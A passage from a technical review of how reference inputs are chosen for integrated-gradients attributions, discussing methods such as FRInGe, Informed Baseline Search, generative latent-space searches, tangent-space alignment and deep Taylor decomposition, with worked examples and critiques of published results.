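Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a meaningful boundary point. The robust ResNet50 was trained against changes with a total length of up to 3.0. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, is about 0.008 per value, or two grey levels. Training against such changes is enough to rule out the near-copy from the earlier linear example, at a distance of 1.3. But a change slightly longer than 3.0 could still be invisible, and the training may not protect every image even against shorter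 changes.

The bigger limitation is that deployed networks often have no adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues say can require a lot of resources without guaranteeing results. Explaining a robustly trained copy instead doesn't solve the problem, because the two networks may use different features. If the deployed network relies on a fragile pattern, an explanation of the copy could hide the pattern an auditor needs to find. BIG is also less necessary for robust networks, since Wang and colleagues conclude that plain IG explains them in effectively the same way, although BIG still concentrated noticeably more attribution inside the box.

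### FRInGe

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) choose the prediction the reference should have, then search for an input that produces it. Following Tan, they use a uniform prediction, so for ImageNet each of the 1,000 classes should have a probability of 0.1%. The target can also be a tie between two classes, but their experiments use only the uniform one. FRInGe starts a new search from each input being explained, whereas Tan uses a single baseline for all inputs.

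The search approaches the uniform prediction through a series of intermediate predictions, or waypoints. These lie along the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. To find the route, FRInGe takes the square root of every class probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the square roots form a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The route runs along the sphere's surface, and squaring the coordinates turns each point back into probabilities.

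For example, suppose a two-class network's prediction starts at (98%, 2%) and the target is (50%, 50%). The square roots of the starting probabilities form an angle of 8.1° with the first axis, and those of the target form an angle of 45°. The halfway point is at 26.6°, which corresponds to (80%, 20%). A simple average would give (74%, 26%). Martino and Tschiatschek prefer this distance because, up to scale, it is the only one that satisfies a standard requirement of statistical theory. That is a good reason to measure changes in predictions this way, but it doesn't show which images produce those predictions.

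To move from the current image $x$ towards the next waypoint, FRInGe calculates a direction $v$ from

$$\big(G + \lambda I + \gamma_{\text{step}} L^\top L\big)\, v = g + \gamma_{\text{prior}} L^\top L\, x$$

and replaces $x$ with $x - \eta v$. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the mismatch between the current prediction and the waypoint. With $G$ and $\lambda$ alone, the equation would favour directions that reduce the mismatch without changing the prediction too abruptly or the image too much. The matrix $L$ measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. The term with $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ penalises rough changes, and the term with $\gamma_{\text{prior}}$ gradually removes roughness from the image itself.

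The step size $\eta$ is the smallest of three limits: one on the estimated change in the prediction, one on the distance moved in pixel space, and a fixed maximum. The pixel-space limit matters where the network barely responds to changes in its input, because the search could otherwise jump past large variations in the gradient.

FRInGe adds up the gradients of the explained class's score along the route. The attributions therefore explain the difference between the input and the point the search reaches, where the network's prediction may not be uniform.

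### Results on six networks

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks. Insertion AUC and deletion AUC are versions of the earlier insertion and deletion scores that fill in missing pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph. Magnitude aligned scoring (MAS) also depends on the size of the attributions. If the restored pixels bring back 80% of the confidence but hold only 50% of the total attribution, MAS-insertion subtracts the 30-point difference from 80% and gives 50%. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

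The table shows the results for ResNet-18. BlurIG, one of the ten methods, collects gradients while it gradually blurs the photograph.

| Method | MAS-insertion | MAS-deletion | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.264 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| FRInGe without smoothness terms | 0.399 | 0.330 | 0.347 | 0.207 |
| BlurIG | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| Expected gradients | 0.423 | 0.368 | 0.398 | 0.165 |
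| IG | 0.443 | 0.359 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| IG² | 0.421 | 0.314 | 0.369 | 0.179 |
| AGI | 0.387 | 0.395 | 0.347 | 0.212 |

FRInGe had the best average MAS-insertion score on five of the six networks, and BlurIG was slightly ahead on VGG-19. FRInGe's improvement over IG is large, but its confidence interval overlaps with BlurIG's on ResNet-18. BlurIG had the best insertion and deletion AUC on all six networks.

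All four measures replace pixels with blurred ones, which may favour methods that also blur or smooth the image. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this as one reason for BlurIG's high AUC scores, and the same bias could help FRInGe. They also tuned FRInGe's settings on some of the photographs used in the evaluation. The tuning score included insertion and deletion AUC but not MAS, so the tuning is less likely to explain FRInGe's MAS results.

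The comparison also provides an independent test of AGI and IG². AGI scored worse than IG on all four measures on every network. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' results for VGG-16, where AGI had the better insertion and deletion scores. IG² had a lower insertion AUC than IG on every network. On Inception-v3 it scored 0.596 against IG's 0.647, although Zhuo and Ge had reported a clear advantage for IG² on that network. The tests differ in detail, and the methods may have used different settings, so these results don't settle which method is better. They show that a method that scores well on one version of the insertion test may not score well on another.

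FRInGe is slow. Explaining one photograph took 44 to 319 seconds on an H100 GPU, about 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps. A faster variant, FRInGe-B, uses only the probability of the explained class and the combined probability of all the others. It aims to lower the explained class's probability to 0.1%, so the network can still confidently assign the reference to another class. FRInGe-B nevertheless had better insertion and deletion AUC than FRInGe on five of the six networks. This suggests that a uniform prediction isn't essential for a high score, although Martino and Tschiatschek tuned the two methods separately.

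### Missing the target

FRInGe gets closer to a uniform prediction on some networks than on others. Martino and Tschiatschek measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a uniform prediction and about 6.9 when the network is certain of one of 1,000 classes. Without the limit on pixel-space steps, the average divergence was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 2.44 for ResNet-50. A value of 2.44 is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 88 classes. The pixel-space limit, which the full method uses, tended to increase the mismatch.

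Without this limit, however, the attributions add up less accurately. Even with it, the error on ResNet-50 averaged 42% of the difference in output that the attributions were supposed to explain, compared with 1% on ResNet-18. If the search stops early, the difference is also smaller than intended, because evidence still present at the endpoint gets no attribution. A user therefore needs to check both the prediction at the endpoint and the sum of the attributions, since choosing a uniform target doesn't guarantee that either is correct.

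### Whether smoothness can replace realism

The smoothness terms account for most of FRInGe's advantage. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed them and retuned the remaining settings, MAS-insertion on ResNet-18 fell from 0.597 to 0.399, below IG's 0.443, and insertion AUC fell below IG's on all six networks. A still simpler version, which followed the waypoints by ordinary gradient descent without $G$, scored slightly higher on MAS-insertion than the version with $G$ but no smoothness terms. The Fisher–Rao calculations therefore don't seem to help much on their own, although the methods were tuned separately, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of each part.

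In an example on ResNet-18, ordinary gradient descent produced an adversarial near-copy of the photograph. The prediction became much less certain while the image looked almost the same, and both the changes and the heatmap were speckled. Using $G$ made the prediction change more steadily, but the speckle remained. With both smoothness terms, the changes became more coherent and concentrated on parts of the object. The penalty on rough changes alone still left speckle, while using only the term that smooths the image removed most of it but hardly moved the prediction towards uniform.

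The penalty discourages speckle but not a uniform change of the same size in pixel space. A common version of $L$ multiplies each pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. Suppose the search adds a checkerboard pattern that raises and lowers alternate pixels by an amount $a$. Away from the edges of the image, $L$ applied to this pattern gives $8a$ or $-8a$ at each pixel. If the search instead raises every pixel by $a$, $L$ applied to that change gives zero.

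This is useful protection, but a smooth image isn't necessarily close to the data. Real photographs have sharp edges, and smoothing them away can move an image further from the data. FRInGe's endpoint may therefore have the same weakness as a blurred reference, which gives little credit to large areas of even colour. Smooth changes can also be adversarial. If a network is very sensitive to a faint tint across the whole picture, the search can make its prediction uncertain by adding that tint while leaving the object fully visible.

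Martino and Tschiatschek scored the heatmaps and not the realism of the endpoints, so their measurements can't show how often this happens. A better test would be to ask people whether the object is still visible at the endpoint, or to compare the endpoint with similar real photographs.

Smoothness helps even less outside images. In the earlier loan example, a realistic applicant's tax must be 0.4 times their income. A table's columns have no natural neighbours, so penalising differences between them would be meaningless, and the search could easily produce an applicant who breaks the tax rule. Martino and Tschiatschek describe the penalty as specific to images and say that other kinds of data need their own version, tested separately. For the loan data, a suitable penalty would have to include the relationship between income and tax, which requires some knowledge of the data distribution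 as well as the network.

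## Restricting the search to realistic inputs

FRInGe's smoothness terms rely only on the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. A collection of real examples contains much more information, such as the rule linking income and tax. A search can use this information by moving only between real examples or only through inputs that a generative model can produce. It can also look for a reference whose attributions follow the directions in which the data vary.

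### Moving between real examples

For a network with two classes, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define the optimal baseline by three conditions. It lies on the decision boundary, it lies within the data distribution, and no other such point is closer to the explained input. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search (IBS), collects points that should meet the first two conditions, and the user then picks the one nearest to the input. IBS finds each point as follows:

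1. Start from a real example $b$ and compute $F(b)$, the network's probability for class 1.
2. Draw a random training example $t$ from the class that is currently behind.
3. Move $b$ part of the way towards $t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both classes have a probability of 50%, within a chosen tolerance.

The size of the move depends on how far the prediction is from a tie:

$$b \leftarrow b + \gamma^k\,\big|F(b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|\,(t - b)$$

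Here $k$ counts the steps so far, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later steps. If the network initially gives class 1 a probability of 98%, the first step covers 48% of the distance to an example of class 0. The published pseudocode, read literally, can draw $t$ from the class that already has the higher probability, so an implementation should follow the written description instead.

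IBS only mixes real examples and never uses the network's gradients, so its results, like the fixed references, are unlikely to be adversarial.

Morasso and colleagues argue that the search can stop only on the boundary because the step length is zero only where $F(b) = 1/2$. This is correct for $\gamma = 1$, but it doesn't show that the search ever reaches the boundary. Suppose class 0 has one example at 0 on a line, class 1 has one at 1, and the probability of class 1 rises from 2% at 0.34 to 98% at 0.66. From 0.34, the search moves 48% of the remaining distance towards 1 and lands on 0.66. It then moves 48% of the way towards 0, back to 0.34, and repeats these two steps forever.

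Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that small pools of examples can cause loops, and they shrink the steps to prevent this. But shrinking the steps can also stop the search too early. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the steps cover at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the remaining distance. Even infinitely many steps cover at most about 71% of the distance to a fixed target. If the boundary is 80% of the way there, the search converges to a point that isn't neutral.

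A simpler procedure is guaranteed to find a point close to the boundary. It starts with the line between two correctly classified examples, one from each class, and repeatedly halves it, keeping the half whose ends the network assigns to different classes. The network's output is continuous, so the line must cross the boundary, and 20 halvings locate a crossing to within a millionth of the line's length. Morasso and colleagues use the same continuity argument to show that a crossing exists. They avoid fixed lines because such lines reach only part of the boundary, but repeating the procedure with many pairs of examples would reduce that problem.

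The second condition, realism, is harder to meet. No step covers more than half the distance to $t$, so the result is always a weighted average of real examples. Averages preserve linear rules, so if every applicant's tax is 0.4 times their income, the same is true of any average of applicants. But most properties of photographs are not linear rules. The average of a cat photograph and a car photograph looks like a double exposure. This is realistic in the sense that it lies between real images, but the network has probably never seen anything like it.

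The first two conditions can also conflict. If two classes are clearly separate, an accurate network usually has its boundary in the gap between them, where there are few real examples. Morasso and colleagues' plots show the baselines between the groups of data. The researchers take this as a sign that IBS finds the relevant part of the boundary, but it also means that the baselines resemble neither group.

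All the tests used synthetic data. Two datasets had two features each, one had three, and the largest consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features each, 53 of which carried information about the class. On the two-feature datasets, the points IBS found matched the boundary computed by SplineCAM, an exact method for two-dimensional problems. For the brain images, Morasso and colleagues checked that the points fell near the boundary in a two-dimensional projection.

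These tests show that IBS can find ties, which a user can verify by running the network on the result. They give little evidence that the explanations are better. The nearest baseline produced only positive attributions, while an arbitrary one produced mixed signs, but the positive signs follow largely from choosing a nearby boundary point. Morasso and colleagues knew which brain features were informative, yet they compared the heatmaps by eye instead of scoring how well each recovered those features.

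Positive attributions can also leave out information that a doctor needs. The volume of a brain region can have a positive attribution for "Alzheimer's disease" whether it is higher or lower than in the reference. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend looking separately at the two factors that IG multiplies, the difference from the baseline and the average gradient, and this is good advice for any baseline.

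### Searching the latent space of a generative model

Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold adversarial examples by changing the input of a generative model, and a search for a reference can do the same. This input is a list of numbers called a latent code. If $g(z)$ is the image produced from the code $z$, the search solves

$$\min_z\ \|g(z) - x\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f(g(z)) - y_0\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the reference close to the explained input $x$, the second pulls the output towards the neutral value $y_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A generative model trained on photographs should turn any ordinary code into something that looks like a photograph, so a search over codes should stay near the data.

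Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, use a version of this search without the first term. They find the code of the explained image, then follow the gradient with respect to the code until the network assigns the image to a target class with a chosen confidence, usually 99%. They present the resulting counterfactual as an explanation in its own right. To get a neutral reference for a two-class network, one would stop at 50% instead, because at 99% the attributions would also have to account for all the evidence that the search added for the target class.

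The chain rule shows why this search avoids most adversarial changes. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $g$, which describes how each pixel responds to each number in the code. The gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top \nabla f$, and a small step of size $\eta$ along it changes the image by

$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^\top \nabla f(x)$$

An ordinary attack would change the image by $\eta\,\nabla f(x)$. The extra factor $JJ^\top$ shrinks the change along all directions in which the generator's images hardly vary.

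For example, suppose the data for the earlier function $f = x_1 + 10x_2$ contain slight noise in $x_2$, and the generator has learned $g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\ 0.01\,z_2)$. In terms of the code, the function is $z_1 + 0.1z_2$, so the search mostly changes $z_1$. Starting from (1, 0), it reaches an output of zero at about (0.010, −0.001). The feature $x_1$ gets 99% of the credit, compared with 1% when using the unrestricted nearest root. With the simpler generator $g(z) = (z, 0)$, the search cannot change $x_2$ and ends at (0, 0).

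With the first generator, $x_2$ can still change, but this takes a much larger change in the code. If the weight on $x_2$ were 1,000 instead of 10, the function would be $z_1 + 10z_2$ in terms of the code, and $x_2$ would get 99% of the credit again. The reference would be about (0.990, −0.001), well within the normal noise. This explanation would be correct, because the network would respond more to the noise in $x_2$ than to $x_1$, but the input and the reference would look the same to a person.

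Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version of this result for normalizing flows, which are invertible generative models whose code has as many numbers as the image has pixels. If the flow is well trained, the factor for directions leading off the data approaches zero as the data become thinner in those directions. For other generative models, the proof also requires that the model can produce all of the data. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that gradient descent on the code matches gradient descent along the data manifold up to terms of second order in the step size, so the guarantee depends on small steps as well as a good generator.

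### Tests of the latent search

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested the search on points along a helix, where they could compute the distance to the data exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance was 2.34 when the search changed the coordinates directly and 0.01 when it changed the code.

They then used flows on handwritten digits, photographs of faces, and chest X-rays. To turn a 4 into a 9, the search closed the gap at the top of the digit without changing the slant or stroke width. To make the network classify a face as blond, the search mostly changed the hair. To turn a healthy chest X-ray into one with an enlarged heart, it brightened the centre of the image. Direct edits to the pixels changed the networks' classifications just as well but looked like noise.

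A simpler type of classifier, trained on each dataset as an independent check, assigned the images from the latent search to the target class much more often than those from direct pixel changes. This suggests that the search changed features that other classifiers also use. The check is weaker for the X-rays, because the simpler classifier was right only 70% of the time on ordinary test images.

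The search also works for regression, where it stops when the output reaches a chosen value. Dombrowski and colleagues used a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall, and set targets close to 0 and 10. Lowering the count replaced people with floor, while raising it added people at the edges of the picture or around dark areas. An empty mall is a natural reference for explaining a count because it is neutral and realistic.

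Dombrowski and colleagues compared their method with one by Joshi and colleagues that penalises distance to the input. The images found with the penalty were more similar to the originals, but the independent classifier assigned them to the target class less often, and they took longer to find. The nearest point the generator can produce is therefore not necessarily the best reference.

A realistic reference can be worth showing next to the heatmap. Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, so a network can rely on size instead of shape. Highlighting a circle's outline would not reveal that the network relies on size, but a counterfactual showing a smaller circle would.

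### Failures in latent space

Flows can reproduce any input exactly, but they need so much memory that they are hard to use for large images. Autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) scale better but reproduce the input only approximately. In one of Dombrowski and colleagues' examples, a GAN failed to reproduce a person's arm. If the arm is missing from the reference, it shows up in the difference between the input and the reference and can receive credit, even though it was removed by the GAN's reconstruction error rather than by the search.

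We can measure how much this matters. If $\tilde{x}$ is the generator's reproduction of the input $x$ and $x'$ is the reference, then

$$f(x) - f(x') = \big[f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\big] + \big[f(\tilde{x}) - f(x')\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the reproduction error. If the score is 5 for the photograph, 4 for its reproduction and 0 for the reference, a fifth of the amount being explained comes from that error. One solution is to explain the reproduction instead of the photograph, but this makes sense only if the network treats the two almost identically.

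The images a generator produces also depend on its training data. A generator trained mostly on adults' X-rays may give a child's scan adult proportions, and the heatmap could then highlight differences between children and adults. A generator can also change unrelated features together. If most blond people in the training photographs wear make-up, a search for blond hair may add make-up too. IG keeps make-up out of the heatmap only if the network ignores it completely. If the network uses both hair and make-up, the heatmap highlights both, and the user can't tell which one the search needed to change.

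Some codes are also unlike any code from the training data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that ordinary gradient steps can reach such codes, where the generator has to extrapolate. Its method assigns longer distances to paths through uncertain regions, so the search enters those regions only when necessary.

Even realistic-looking images can be adversarial. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) compares a method for finding counterfactuals with an attack that searches for natural-looking adversarial examples. Both search the codes of a generative model, and the paper proves a bound on how much their results can differ when they use the same generator. Searching through codes is therefore not enough to ensure that the result is an explanation rather than an adversarial example.

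*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in experiments with a powerful GAN. The paper's method, PCG, starts with a path from the input to a real example of the target class. It adjusts the path so that the features of an adversarially trained network change as little as possible along it. It then moves the endpoint closer to the input while keeping the endpoint in the target class. The table shows the paper's results for photographs of animals.

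| Method | Searches that changed the class | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search with distance penalty | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues' search | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian search | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. Robust FID is a version that is less sensitive to adversarial patterns. The semantic margin is positive if the result lies among real examples of the target class when compared using robust features.

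All four methods changed the network's answer more than 90% of the time, so success at reaching the target output doesn't show that a reference is meaningful. The first two methods have negative margins, meaning their results often didn't resemble the class the network assigned them to. These results are much worse than Dombrowski and colleagues' own, perhaps because the generators and images were different. The comparison also favours PCG, because PCG and two of the measures rely on robust features. However, Zaher and colleagues used a separate robust network to check their distance measurements.

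Like explaining a robustly trained copy, PCG can miss a fragile pattern that the explained network relies on, which is a drawback for an auditor. PCG's endpoint also belongs to the other class, so it isn't a tie. In addition to the network being explained, PCG needs a generator and a robust network. Each generator that Zaher and colleagues built themselves took about 140 hours to train on an H100 GPU.

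*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses several networks instead of one robust network. It trains a flow on how strongly the networks agree about each input, then looks for counterfactuals that remain probable under the data at every required level of agreement. Users can change the required level without retraining the flow. Requiring agreement should exclude many blind spots of a single network, which is a drawback, as with PCG, for someone who wants to find them.

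### Infilling and diffusion models

In the cartoon of the building among trees, only the building disappears. Infilling imitates this by removing a region and using a generative model to fill it to match its surroundings. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) compares several ways of filling the region, including a GAN designed for infilling, and reports the classifier's confidence in the original class after each fill. In one photograph of a fish, the heatmap highlights a compact part of the net around it. The paper suggests that the classifier uses the net as context, which an earlier method's heatmap didn't show.

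Infilling has an advantage over the latent search because everything outside the hole stays identical to the input and gets no attribution. But a person or an algorithm has to choose the hole, and the heatmap can only highlight pixels inside it. The filled-in image also may not be neutral. If the fish disappears but the net remains, the classifier may still give "fish" a fairly high probability. If the hole is too small, the infilling model may restore the missing part of the fish.

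Diffusion models are another source of realistic images. They learn to remove noise that a fixed process has added to an image $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The image keeps about 89% of its contrast at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$, but only about 32% at 0.1. The model learns to reverse this process in small steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new image.

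*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) searches the latent space of large, general-purpose models of this type to keep the counterfactuals realistic. This can save the user from training a generator for every dataset. However, a general-purpose model may have been trained on images that have little in common with medical scans or wafer maps. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) generate counterfactuals with flow matching, a related technique that learns to move random noise smoothly towards the data. Newer generators should reduce the reproduction error and produce sharper references, but a more capable generator can also produce more kinds of adversarial images.

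### Attributions that follow the data

We can check whether the attribution, rather than the reference, is realistic. The tangent space of the data manifold at an image contains the small changes that lead to other realistic images, such as making a pen stroke slightly thicker. Random speckle lies almost entirely outside this space. An attribution has one number per pixel, so we can treat it as a change to the image and split it into a part inside the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it.

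In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) propose that an attribution is a meaningful explanation only if it lies in the tangent space. They divide the length of the part inside the tangent space by the attribution's total length. To know the tangent space exactly, they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used it to generate a new dataset from codes of 10 numbers each. The images have 1,024 pixels, so the ratio for a random heatmap is about $\sqrt{10/1024}$, or 0.1. The ratio averaged 0.31 for the gradient of an ordinary network, 0.40 for the gradient times the input, and 0.68 for the gradient of an adversarially trained network.

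They also asked people to compare pairs of heatmaps, without telling them that the images were explanations:

| Comparison | Question | Chose the heatmap with the higher fraction | Chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and plain gradient, for photographs | Which highlights the object better? | 217 | 36 |
| Parts of an attribution inside and outside the tangent space, for digits | Which is more structured? | 580 | 0 |
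| Two random attributions for the same digit | Which is more structured? | 315 | 143 |

The last comparison is the most informative because participants still noticed a difference, even though the average fractions were close (0.38 and 0.32). But they judged how the heatmaps looked, not whether the heatmaps correctly described the network.

Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the network. They also removed the highest-ranked features, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. On the digits, a ranking based on the tangent space alone did better than any of the explanation methods. A heatmap can therefore look convincing and score well while describing only the data. They conclude that lying in the tangent space is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

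An engineer could dispute even the word "necessary". If a network relies on a pattern outside the tangent space, Bordt and colleagues would not count a heatmap of that pattern as an explanation, however much the network depends on it. This is the earlier dispute about whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data. High accuracy doesn't remove the conflict. Bordt and colleagues prove that a network can classify every test example correctly while its gradient lies in the tangent space for almost half of the examples and is perpendicular to it for almost half.

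### Choosing the reference by its attribution

Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, turn the idea into a rule for choosing a baseline. If $A(x')$ is the IG attribution with the baseline $x'$, and $P$ projects a vector onto the tangent space at the input, the part of the attribution outside the tangent space is $A(x') - P A(x')$. They use gradient descent to look for the baseline that minimises its squared length:

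$$E(x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|A(x') - P A(x')\big\|^2$$

This is zero exactly when the whole attribution lies in the tangent space. An autoencoder provides the tangent space, because the derivatives of its output with respect to the code show how realistic images can vary. Manifold integrated gradients, by contrast, uses a curved path from the baseline to the input but does not specify which baseline to use.

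On example images from three datasets, the squared fraction of the attribution inside the tangent space was 0.92 to 0.95 with this baseline, compared with 0.05 to 0.24 with all-zero, noisy and farthest-image baselines. Alignment improved consistently across four datasets, but this mainly shows that the optimisation works, because the search optimises alignment directly.

Simpson and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10 the usual baselines did worse than a random heatmap, but this may be a mistake. Their measure is the square of Bordt and colleagues' fraction, yet they compare it with the unsquared value for a random heatmap. With 144 tangent directions and 3,072 pixel values, the unsquared value is about 0.22, but they should compare against the squared value, which is about 0.05. An attribution with a squared fraction of 0.1 would then be better than random, although it would look worse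 when compared with 0.22.

Another problem with $E$ is that it shrinks as the baseline approaches the input, because the attribution shrinks to zero even if its direction doesn't improve. Simpson and colleagues exclude the input itself as a baseline, but not points arbitrarily close to it. It would be better to maximise the fraction of the attribution inside the tangent space and separately require a neutral output, which their criterion doesn't include.

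Most importantly, a suitable baseline can produce almost any heatmap. For a linear function with weights $w_i$, the attribution of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. To give each feature a chosen attribution $v_i$, we only have to set

$$x'_i = x_i - \frac{v_i}{w_i}$$

This works whenever no weight is zero. In the example $f = 3a + b - 2$, where $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, the tangent space at (1, 1) contains only changes that affect both features equally, so an attribution in that space must give them equal credit. The baseline (2/3, 0) has an output of 0 and gives each feature an attribution of 1. But this baseline is off the data, since $a$ and $b$ differ, and the equal credit hides that the network gives $a$ three times as much weight as $b$. The realistic root (0.5, 0.5) gives attributions of 1.5 and 0.5, which don't lie in the tangent space.

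A realistic reference and a tangent attribution are therefore different requirements, and in this example no root meets both. In theory, Simpson and colleagues require the baseline to lie on the manifold, but $E$ has no term that keeps it there. The fraction inside the tangent space seems more useful as a warning sign than for choosing the reference. A low value suggests that the heatmap has a lot of speckle, whichever baseline produced it.

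### Requirements, costs and guarantees

| | Moving between examples | Searching latent codes | Tangential alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Examples of both classes and the network's outputs | A generator for similar data, the input's code and the network's gradients | An autoencoder and the network's gradients |
| Main cost | Running the network repeatedly | Training the generator, then a search for each input | Training the autoencoder, then a search for each input |
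| Neutral output | Yes, if the search reaches a tie | Yes, if the search reaches its target | Not required |
| Closeness to the data | An average of real examples, which may look like a double exposure | Only with a well-trained generator and small steps | Required in theory, but not part of the search objective |
| Protection against adversarial patterns | Strong, as it uses no gradients | Partial | Indirect, through the heatmap |

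For tabular data with simple linear rules, averaging real examples takes little computation and may be enough. Averaging images overlays them, which usually gives a worse comparison than an image from a good generator, so the extra computation for a generator is easier to justify.

The two approaches can also be combined by halving the line between the codes of two real examples instead of the line between their pixels. If the network still assigns the generator's reproductions of the two examples to different classes, the line between their codes must contain a tie, because both the generator and the network are continuous. Every candidate then comes from the generator, and the search needs no gradients. However, Zaher and colleagues found that straight lines between codes can pass through images with warped shapes and mixed features of both classes. Those images are most likely around the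 middle of the line, where a tie is also likely, so a user should look at the image before using it as a reference.

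## Choosing references layer by layer inside the network

All the searches so far look for a reference among complete inputs, such as photographs. Montavon and colleagues instead proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which treats each neuron as a small function of the neurons that feed it and computes a root point for each one directly from a formula. Explaining a prediction takes one forward pass to compute the activations and one backward pass to divide up the output.

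The backward pass starts with the score of the class being explained and divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer. Each neuron then divides its share, called its relevance, among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels. If every step preserves the total, the pixel attributions add up to the score.

### The root of a single neuron

A ReLU neuron $j$ with inputs $a_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$ computes

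$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Suppose for now that its relevance $R_j$ equals this output. If the output is zero, there is nothing to divide. Otherwise, we pick a direction $v$ and move from the inputs against it until the weighted sum plus the bias reaches zero. This happens at the root

$$\tilde a = a - \frac{R_j}{\sum_i w_{ij} v_i}\, v$$

The slope of an active neuron with respect to input $i$ is $w_{ij}$, so the Taylor formula gives that input the contribution

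$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

These contributions add up to $R_j$ for any direction that reaches a root, with no remainder, because the neuron is linear all the way to the root. Choosing a reference therefore means choosing a direction, and each standard rule uses a different one.

A neuron with input activations (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and no bias outputs 1. Its roots lie where the two activations are equal.

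| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) | (4/3, −1/3) |
| z+ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| w² | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Every row adds up to 1, but the second activation counts as evidence against the output, as irrelevant, or as half the evidence for it, depending on the rule.

### Deriving the rules

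Montavon and colleagues derive most of these directions from the values that a neuron's inputs can take. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the direction can be the weights themselves, $v_i = w_{ij}$, which leads to the nearest root. The resulting w² rule gives each input a share proportional to its squared weight, as in the earlier formula for a linear score.

The nearest root may be impossible if the inputs come from another ReLU layer, whose activations can't be negative. For activations (3, 0.5) and weights (1, 2), it is (2.2, −1.1). The z+ rule therefore lowers only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its size, and leaves the others alone. If it lowered them all the way to zero, only negative weights would remain, and a neuron without a positive bias would be off. There must be a root somewhere along the way, and no activation becomes negative before reaching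 it. With $w^+_{ij}$ for the positive part of a weight, the rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

An input with a negative weight gets no relevance because it has the same value at the root. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* states the conditions as positive inputs and a negative bias.

Pixels have both a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$. For the first layer, Montavon and colleagues move each pixel with a positive weight towards its lowest value and each pixel with a negative weight towards its highest. At the end of this path, every pixel has the value least favourable to the neuron. The neuron is then certain to be off, provided that zero lies within the pixel range and the bias isn't positive. The direction is $a_i - l_i$ for positive weights and $a_i - h_i$ for negative ones, which gives

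$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij} - l_i w^+_{ij} - h_i w^-_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \big(a_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w^+_{i'j} - h_{i'} w^-_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j$$

where $w^-_{ij}$ is the negative part of the weight. A black pixel can get credit under this rule if its weight is negative, since a brighter pixel would have suppressed the neuron. IG with a black reference would give the same pixel nothing.

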